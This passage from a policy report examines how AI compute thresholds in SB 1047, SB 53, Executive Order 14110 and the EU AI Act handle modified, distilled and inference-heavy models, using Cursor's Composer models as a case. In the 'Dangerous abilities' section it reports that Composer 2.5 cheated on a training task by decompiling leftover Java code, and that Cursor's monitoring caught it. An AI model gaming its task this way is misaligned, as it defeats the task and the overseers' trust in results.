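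The public first learned that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5 from people in the AI community, who worked it out after the launch, according to BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*. Moonshot then confirmed this in a post, reproduced by Willison (2026), that described Cursor's work as "continued pretraining & high-compute RL training" under an authorised commercial partnership. About two months later, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* openly named the same version of Kimi K2.5 as the new model's base.

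Cursor has disclosed what shares of the compute went to the base model and to its own training, but not the number of operations. Lee Robinson of Cursor said the base model accounted for about a quarter of Composer 2's compute, according to Digital Applied (2026). For Composer 2.5, Cursor published a chart that, according to both Build Fast with AI and BestHub, attributes 7.5 percent of the compute to Kimi K2, 7.5 percent to Kimi K2.5 and 85 percent to Cursor. Since pretraining Kimi K2 took about 3.0×10^24 operations, these shares imply about 3.4×10^25 for Cursor's part and about 4.0×10^25 in total.

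| Stage of Composer 2.5 | Company | Share | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 7.5% | 3.0×10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 7.5% | 3.0×10^24 |
| Later training | Cursor | 85% | 3.4×10^25 |
| Total | | 100% | 4.0×10^25 |

The same method puts Composer 2 at about 2.4×10^25 operations, of which Cursor added 1.8×10^25. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, Cursor's part would cost about $25 million. Synopticon Research, an unsigned website, estimates $26 million from Moonshot's costs. It also gives an alternative estimate of $35 million, because Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger described "a 4x scale-up" without making clear whether the 4x included the base model's compute.

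The main uncertainty is whether the unlabelled chart shows operations or chip time. If it shows chip time, the conversion changes, because chips are idle more in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI assumes that they reach 5 to 20 percent of peak speed there, compared with 15 to 35 percent in pretraining. Using the middle of each range would halve Cursor's part and lower the total to about 2.3×10^25. But Cursor used Nvidia's newer B300 chips for Composer 2, which perform more operations per hour than older chips, and this pushes the estimate back up. Composer 2.5 is probably below 10^26, since the original estimate would have to be too low by a factor of 2.5 for it to reach that level, but that margin is not large given the estimate's reliance on an unlabelled chart.

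Cursor's 3.4×10^25 operations are close to the 4×10^25 that the second company adds in models B and D, so those examples are now plausible. Added to a base model trained with 7×10^25 operations, the same training would have brought the total to 1.04×10^26.

How much Cursor gained depends on the benchmark. The scores below are from Cursor's report. Where there are two numbers, Cursor measured the first and the developer reported the second.

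| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 / 50.8 | 61.7 | 66.5 / 75.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 / 73.0 | 73.7 | 76.8 |

On CursorBench, which Cursor built from its engineers' coding sessions, later training closed about nine tenths of the gap between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing bugs, Composer 2 scores less than a point higher than Moonshot reports for Kimi K2.5, its base model. Part of the CursorBench gain must come from practice with Cursor's software, which Kimi K2.5 had never used. That helps Cursor's customers, but it is not a general improvement in programming ability.

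Composer 2.5 improved further. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, describes it as rivaling Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in software engineering at a fraction of the price. The article also calls it a specialist and notes that Cursor doesn't need a generalist. When Cursor announced Composer 2.5, it said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. By the estimate above, that would be about 4×10^26 operations, well over the threshold.

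### Distillation

In the best-known demonstration, from January 2025, DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to produce about 800,000 worked examples, then fine-tuned several smaller open models on them. DeepSeek reports in the R1 paper that one of these models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. When DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning to the same 32-billion-parameter base model, without R1's examples, the resulting model solved only 47.0 percent.

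If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, training the student on them for one pass took 6 × (3.2×10^10) × (4×10^9) ≈ 8×10^20 operations, which would cost about $1,100 at $2 an hour. That is less than 0.001% of 10^26 and a tiny fraction of the student's own pretraining, so the addition would be negligible even if the average length were off by a factor of ten.

The experiment is limited evidence about model E. Mathematics problems have answers that a computer can check, so DeepSeek could discard bad examples before training on them. R1's base also used only 37 billion parameters per token, so R1 was not vastly larger than its student by that measure. None of the students outperformed R1, and DeepSeek concluded that going beyond current abilities might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

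By 2026 developers were also distilling a model from itself. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor looked for places where an attempt went wrong, such as a call to a tool that didn't exist, and inserted a short hint, such as a list of the available tools. The model with the hint then served as the teacher for the same model without it. Cursor used this method for coding style and communication as well as tool errors, but did not publish a separate figure for how much it helped. The method complicates a compute count in a different way from model E, because the teacher and student share weights and the teaching happens during reinforcement learning itself.

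### Inference compute and tools

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute measured how inference compute affects a dangerous ability. It had seven models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with different token limits. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved the results by up to 59 percent. The gains showed no sign of leveling off, and the person running the attack needed no special skill to get them.

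Newer models raised performance more than extra inference compute did. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8, almost six times as many. Ten times the inference compute raised performance by a factor of 1.6 at best.

The extra tokens add very little computation, though. For a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token, processing 100 million tokens takes about 8×10^18 operations, roughly a millionth of the pretraining estimate for GLM-5. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has also fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. An attack that is too expensive for most people one year may therefore be affordable the next, with no change to the model's weights.

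Epoch AI agrees that when a model can solve a task with more inference compute, spending compute on inference often seems more efficient than spending it on more reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning can also enable a model to do tasks that the earlier model could not have done however long it worked. Inference compute and later training are therefore only partly interchangeable, and a model like F has a limit on what it can do that a model like A may not have.

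Cursor's report helps show how much a model's score depends on its harness, the software around the model. It lists the Terminal-Bench scores of other companies' models in Cursor's harness beside the scores those companies report. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 64.8 in Cursor's harness, 12.5 points below the 77.3 that OpenAI reported. OpenAI's safety filters refused three of the tasks in Cursor's test, which explains some of the gap, and the settings may also have differed in other ways. GLM-5 scored slightly higher in Cursor's harness than in Z.ai's own figures, 59.6 against 56.2. A harness that suits one model may lower another's score, so a single test can understate what a model can do.

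### Narrow gains and the effect of the base

The strongest results for later training come from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. To test whether reinforcement learning does more than make a model more reliable at things it could already do, researchers give the model many attempts at each problem and check whether at least one succeeds. If training only made the model choose its best method more often, its average score would rise but this "best-of-K" score would not.

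For Composer 2, both rose throughout training, and Cursor concludes that the model was learning to solve problems it could not solve before. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the suspicion, but it covers only coding tasks. The base model may also have been able to solve some of these problems if given more attempts.

The base model still strongly affects the result of later training. Cursor took a smaller Qwen model, gave it three different amounts of continued pretraining on code, and then applied identical reinforcement learning to each version. The versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it. So a company that modifies an open model inherits that model's strengths, and the developer of a larger base model can apply the same later training to a better starting point. Cursor's decision to train a bigger model from scratch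 suggests that it expected to gain more from that than from a third round of training on Kimi K2.5.

### Dangerous abilities

California's law, for example, addresses catastrophic risk, including help with biological weapons, serious cyberattacks and loss of control, and none of the laws is concerned with code quality. Gains in ordinary programming are a poor substitute for tests of these dangers, though the skills involved sometimes overlap. During training, Composer 2.5 was supposed to rewrite features that Cursor had deleted from a program, but in one case it decompiled leftover Java code to reconstruct what was missing. Cursor caught this with monitoring tools and treated it as cheating. Decompiling is also useful for finding weaknesses in other people's software, and the model developed this skill while training for something else.

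AISI, the UK institute, directly compared open and closed models on 70 narrow cyber tasks, allowing five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another open model, was comparable to a model released five months before it. In AISI's 2025 tests, open models had been 6 to 10 months behind closed ones. AISI cautions against using the result to predict how future open models will do.

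CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. This is consistent with AISI's result, because AISI matched GLM-5.2 with models that were already several months old. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch's index of cyber ability. That lag is somewhat longer than the four months for general ability, although the two figures cover different periods.

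The same pattern is less likely to hold for biological weapons. A program can check within seconds whether an exploit works, so a developer can run millions of training attempts, but checking advice on growing a pathogen requires a laboratory. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may therefore improve a model's biological weapons capabilities much less than its hacking capabilities. Distillation doesn't have this limit, because a student model can copy a teacher's explanations on any subject, even when a program can't check them. Model E could in principle learn dangerous biological knowledge more easily than model A could discover it through trial and error.

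In hacking, at least, the threshold seems to gain time more than it separates safe models from dangerous ones. If the lag holds and open-weight developers stay below 10^26, an ability that first appears in a closed model above the threshold will appear about half a year later in a model that anyone can download and train further.

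## The gaps compared and the proposed repairs

The table compares how the four texts treat the finished version of each test model, excluding any duties that apply to its base model. The entries are based on the assumptions that the companies are American, an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, and a court would have corrected the misplaced $10 million condition in SB 1047. Where the wording supports more than one answer, the entry is "disputed", followed by the more likely result.

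| Model | Executive Order 14110 | Draft regulation | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Disputed, probably covered | Disputed, probably not covered | Disputed, probably covered | Covered |
| B | Disputed, probably covered | Not covered | Disputed, probably not covered | Disputed, probably not covered |
| C | Disputed, probably covered | Not covered | Covered, through Company 1 | Disputed, probably not covered |
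| D | Disputed, probably covered | Not covered | Covered, through Company 2 | Disputed, probably not covered |
| E | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| F | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

SB 53 settled the dispute over model A by counting a company's own later training toward the threshold. But it omits SB 1047's separate rule for heavy fine-tuning, so the second company in model D probably has no duties. The executive order looks broadest, but it required only reports, and if it is read to cover B and D, it also covers every trivial copy of C's base.

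None of the four texts covers gaps E or F, since none counts a teacher model's training or the compute used to answer questions. Better rules for assigning training to companies would fix B and D but not E or F.

### The case for a simple number

Caputo doubts that thresholds based on pretraining scale will work for much longer. He argues that while companies improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining, regulators could see who was gathering enough chips for a very large run and could confine the rules to a few rich companies. If progress comes from reasoning techniques or synthetic data instead, demand for pretraining chips may fall, and more companies could catch up.

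He suggests that regulators track new methods rather than every company, assess similar models as a group, and look for other bottlenecks, such as specialised data. He concedes that artificially preserving a bottleneck could protect incumbents, and that a government able to monitor AI use closely could abuse that power.

Only part of what Caputo predicted in early 2025 has happened. Reasoning has become a major source of ability, and open-weight developers now trail the leaders by months while apparently using far less compute. But the largest training runs have kept growing, and few companies can afford them. The 10^26 threshold is therefore still useful for finding the companies with the most compute, but much less useful for finding the most capable models.

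*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for Governor Newsom's working group, takes a similar view of compute. It compares thresholds based on the developer (its headcount, for example), the cost of training, the model's test results and the model's effect on the public. It also considers when each quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does well on timing, since test results come only after training and user numbers later still. Timing matters because a rule about choosing training data is of little use if a company learns only after release that the rule applies to it.

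They conclude that lawmakers should not use training compute alone, but that it may work as an easy first filter. That is a good defence of a simple threshold, because a first filter can misjudge many models as long as someone then examines them more closely. SB 53 has no such second stage, so its duties depend on whether a model's training compute exceeds 10^26 operations, regardless of how dangerous the model is.

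Bommasani and colleagues point to the European Union's AI Act as a more flexible design. The European Commission can classify a model below the 10^25 threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as benchmark results or the number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert it to models that the threshold misses. They say much less about modified models. In a footnote, they describe the treatment of derivatives as essential to keeping duties proportionate and suggest that the original developer and a later modifier might have different duties, but they don't propose a dividing line.

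### Counting everything a project uses

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier propose seven principles, the first of which would widen the count to include everything technical that a developer spends on a project, such as creating data, training a teacher model, testing, and building versions it later abandoned. Otherwise, they argue, developers will shift work into whatever the rules leave out. Their example is DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported that the model's direct development cost less than $6 million, but that figure left out the training of R1, the reasoning model from which V3 had learned.

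Under this principle, model E's status depends on who trained the teacher. If the same company trained both models, the total is 2.05×10^26 operations and E is covered. If E's developer bought the teacher's answers from another company, it would count what it bought, which is presumably the computation used to generate the answers and not the teacher's whole training. E would then stay far below the threshold. If the teacher was another developer's open model, its training would not count.

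Counting a teacher's training in full can also give odd results. A developer that distilled a teacher trained with 2×10^26 operations into a tiny model for phones would have a "frontier model" far too weak to cause a catastrophe. In DeepSeek's case, each model's total could include part of the other's, because DeepSeek also made R1 by training V3 further. A minimum size for the student, like the $5 million floor in New York's dropped distillation clause, would exclude the phone model. A ban on counting the same operations twice would fix the overlap in DeepSeek's totals.

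Using a finished model is not part of developing it, so the compute F uses to write long answers to users would still not count. But F might be covered anyway if its developer had used more than 5×10^25 operations on failed attempts and experiments for the same project. The total would then pass 10^26 for reasons unrelated to F's tools or reasoning. Counting more kinds of compute without raising the 10^26 figure in effect lowers the threshold, and legislators should make that choice openly.

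Critics often object that wider counting would burden small companies that modify other people's models. Casper and colleagues avoid this by exempting open resources that a developer gets free from others, partly because the compute behind them is often impossible to trace. Company 2 therefore counts only its own operations, and B, C and D all stay uncovered. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer might still have to count its own recent open releases, for example from the previous six months, so that it couldn't publish a base model and then treat it as exempt.

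They also treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer. B would be covered if its two companies had agreed to build it together, though it is unclear whether a commercial partnership like Cursor's with Moonshot would be enough.

The objection that nobody could verify a wider count is harder to answer. Outsiders can sometimes estimate the compute used in a final training run from published figures, but they can't see abandoned runs or private synthetic data. Casper and colleagues propose itemised reports that regulators can audit, similar to the financial accounts companies already file. The reports would use reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable.

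That should work for a company that accepts it is covered, but it does little about one that decides its total is 9×10^25 and files nothing. Bommasani and colleagues warn of this problem, citing earlier AI policy in New York, where companies decided for themselves whether they were covered and few showed any sign of complying. A lower threshold for filing the accounts, perhaps half the main one, would help.

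Another principle would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, so that a compute threshold doesn't discourage it. Developers could exploit this exemption. If Company 1 attributed a quarter of model A's reinforcement learning to teaching it to refuse dangerous requests, the total would drop to exactly 10^26 and A would no longer be covered. The proposal would require an auditable justification, but much safety training also makes a model more useful, and separating the two purposes would be difficult.

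They also want either cost or compute alone to trigger duties, whereas SB 1047 required a model to pass both thresholds. Human-written data is expensive but takes no computation. F's training would cost about $70 million at $2 an hour, so a separate $100 million threshold would cover F if its developer had also spent more than $30 million on human-written data.

### A separate threshold for companies that modify models

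Models B and D need a rule for the second company. In the European Union, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes this as an "indicative criterion" that applies to later modifiers, not to the original developer. The duties are normally limited to the modification. But if the original model posed a systemic risk, a modifier that exceeds the one-third threshold has the duties of a systemic-risk provider, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains.

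If an American state applied the one-third test to modified models with a total above 10^26, the test would cover B, at 57 percent of its base, and exempt D, at 20 percent, as the 25 percent test in SB 1047's June draft would. C would also be exempt.

Under a one-third threshold, the larger the base model, the more compute a modifier could add without taking on any duties. If an open base model took 5×10^26 operations to train, about as many as Grok 4, a company could add 1.6×10^26 and stay under a third of the base's compute. SB 53 would cover that company because its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

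Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* describes the European fallback for modifiers who cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute. Their threshold is a third of 10^25 operations if the original is a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 if it is another general-purpose model. In D's case the fallback threshold would be 3.3×10^24, so Company 2 would have duties only if it couldn't find out or estimate the original model's compute. The fallback does give modifiers a reason to press developers to publish their compute totals.

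An American rule could avoid this by using a fixed number from the start. A third of 10^26 is about 3.3×10^25, close to the 3×10^25 in SB 1047. A state could apply that number to anyone whose further training produces a model with total training compute above 10^26, whether or not the base model was already above 10^26. This would be SB 1047's fine-tuning rule without the requirement that the base model already be covered. It would cover B and D and exempt C.

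Small modifiers would face a negligible burden, because 3.3×10^25 operations cost about $47 million at $2 an hour. Verification would still be imperfect, since Company 2 would have to estimate the base's total in a case like B, and two unconnected companies could each add 2×10^25 operations and stay below the limit. Even so, this modest change would fix the two cases in which a company can spend tens of millions of dollars on training and have no duties.

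### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes regulating companies, which would avoid most counting problems. Its sample trigger is spending, or planning to spend, more than $1 billion in a calendar year on research and development of broadly capable AI. The rules would apply to everything such a company does at the frontier, including its smaller models, so they could cover E and F if a large enough company built them.

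Part of their argument is that counting will get harder. If models learn continuously while people use them, regulators will have to decide whether all that use is training. A billion long answers from a 405-billion-parameter model take about 8×10^25 operations, so a popular model might pass the threshold through use alone if that use counts. Suppose instead that a frontier model discovers a more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a new model with fewer than 10^26 operations. Someone would have to decide whether the new model counts because a covered one helped create it, and whether the next model it helps design counts too, and different states could decide differently.

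The paper also points out that some dangers don't come from any one model's properties. A developer might fail to protect a powerful training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. The paper compares AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a drug manufacturer's actions usually don't make a drug more dangerous after it ships.

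Reporting could also be simpler if companies disclosed dangerous new abilities at regular intervals and whenever they made a major change, because no one would have to decide whether the result was a "substantially modified version".

However, the $1 billion trigger would exempt a lot of training. At $2 an hour, that sum buys about 7×10^26 operations. A company could train model A and the base of C and D in the same year for about $435 million in computing and have no duties, unless it also spent very heavily on salaries and other research. Company 2 spent only $56 million on computing for B and D. The spending must also be aimed at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, and a company like Cursor could argue that it only builds coding models.

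Ball and Ramakrishnan are confident that developers can be prevented from evading the rules by dividing their spending among subsidiaries, because American law already has ways to treat companies under common control as one, and because there are so few frontier companies that the attempt would be obvious. They are less confident about small developers. They admit that their approach might not be adequate if models well behind the frontier became able to help people make biological weapons, and that they have no very good answer to that problem.

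Bommasani and colleagues object to company-size tests because firms like DeepSeek are small and because such tests may include huge companies that are merely trying out AI. The second objection is fair for a revenue test like the one in SB 53, but not for a test based on AI spending.

The two approaches can also be combined. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a law that would cover all of a company's risky activities once it trained one model above 10^26 operations. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 worked partly this way, so it could have applied to E, like F, if the same company also had a model above the threshold. A combined trigger seems better than the $1 billion test on its own, because California could add it without losing anything SB 53 already covers.

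### Testing what models can do

A capability test could cover any of the six models. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that such a test would also stay accurate as training became more efficient.

In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado argues that the 10^26 compute threshold covers harmless models and misses capable ones made by distillation. Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI, the federal testing centre, develop a capability-based definition of frontier AI with industry and update it regularly.

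The main drawback is that a duty beginning before training, such as SB 1047's safety protocol requirement, cannot depend on a test of the finished model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if dangerous abilities triggered legal duties, developers would have a reason not to look for them. That would be especially harmful now because the public relies on developers for much of what it knows about these risks. Government testing would reduce the problem, but the federal hacking test introduced in 2026 is voluntary.

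A compute threshold would still be useful as a filter because no agency could test every model. At Europe's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, models A, B, C, D and F would go on to testing, but E, at 5×10^24, would not. A threshold low enough to include E would cover training runs costing about $7 million, which many more developers could afford.

Even at 10^25, the filter would select every lightly modified copy of a large base. Testing the base once, after removing its safeguards and fine-tuning it on dangerous tasks, would cost less than testing every copy. It would reveal much of what modifications like C could do, but not what a company with D's budget could add.

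The Institute for Law & AI also describes a definition of frontier models based on what regulators don't yet know. American law on toxic chemicals takes a similar approach, requiring a company to get a licence to make any substance that isn't on a government list of known ones. An AI model would count as frontier until regulators understood its abilities and risks. It would be hard to decide when they understood a model well enough, because a derivative model might resemble a well-understood base in every respect except that somebody had removed its safeguards.

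### Letting an agency update the definition

The Reason Foundation notes that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations when President Biden signed his order in October 2023 would take about 2×10^25 by December 2026, less than half of model F's training. By mid-2029 it would take only 5×10^24, the same as model E. A fixed number in a statute therefore needs regular revision, and an agency can usually act faster than a legislature.

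Whether the threshold should rise or fall is less clear, and depends on its purpose. If it is meant to cover every model above a given level of danger, it should fall as training becomes more efficient, which would eventually include F and then E. If it is meant to cover only the most advanced models, it should rise as developers train larger ones.

SB 53 leaves it unclear whether its compute threshold should rise or fall. The California Department of Technology must advise on keeping the definition focused on models "at the frontier", which suggests a higher threshold. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for the September hearing, justifies the department's review partly on the grounds that a model capable of catastrophic harm may come to need less compute.

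Changing the number may not be enough either. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of supercomputers by how many millions of operations they could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon caught up, and the Clinton administration had to revise the limit repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best", according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. SB 1047 would have had the same weakness, since its agency could adjust the two operation counts but not replace them with another measure. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that rules include a way to change the metric as well as the number.

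The law would also normally require a federal agency to publish a proposal, take comments and respond to them, which can take from a few months to several years. An agency can skip steps for good cause, as the Bureau of Industry and Security did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on chip exports to China.

Courts have also become less willing to accept an agency's reading of an unclear law. In 2011, a federal court let the Department of Energy treat motors of up to three horsepower as "small electric motors", because the statute was ambiguous and the department's reading was reasonable. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, unless Congress has given the agency the power to define the term.

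If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, for example, and an agency then decided that Company 2 must count the base model's operations, a company could challenge that decision in court. Congress could prevent most such disputes by explicitly authorising the agency to define who counts as a developer. If the authorisation were too broad, however, a court might object that Congress had handed the agency a major policy decision. State courts apply their own rules on these questions.

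California's Department of Technology can only advise, and the Reason Foundation is unsure whether it can persuade the legislature to act. According to the committee's analysis, the department may suggest criteria based on capabilities as well as a new compute threshold. The department's review also covers the definition of a frontier developer, so it could recommend that a company that adds 3×10^25 operations to someone else's model be required to report on the result.
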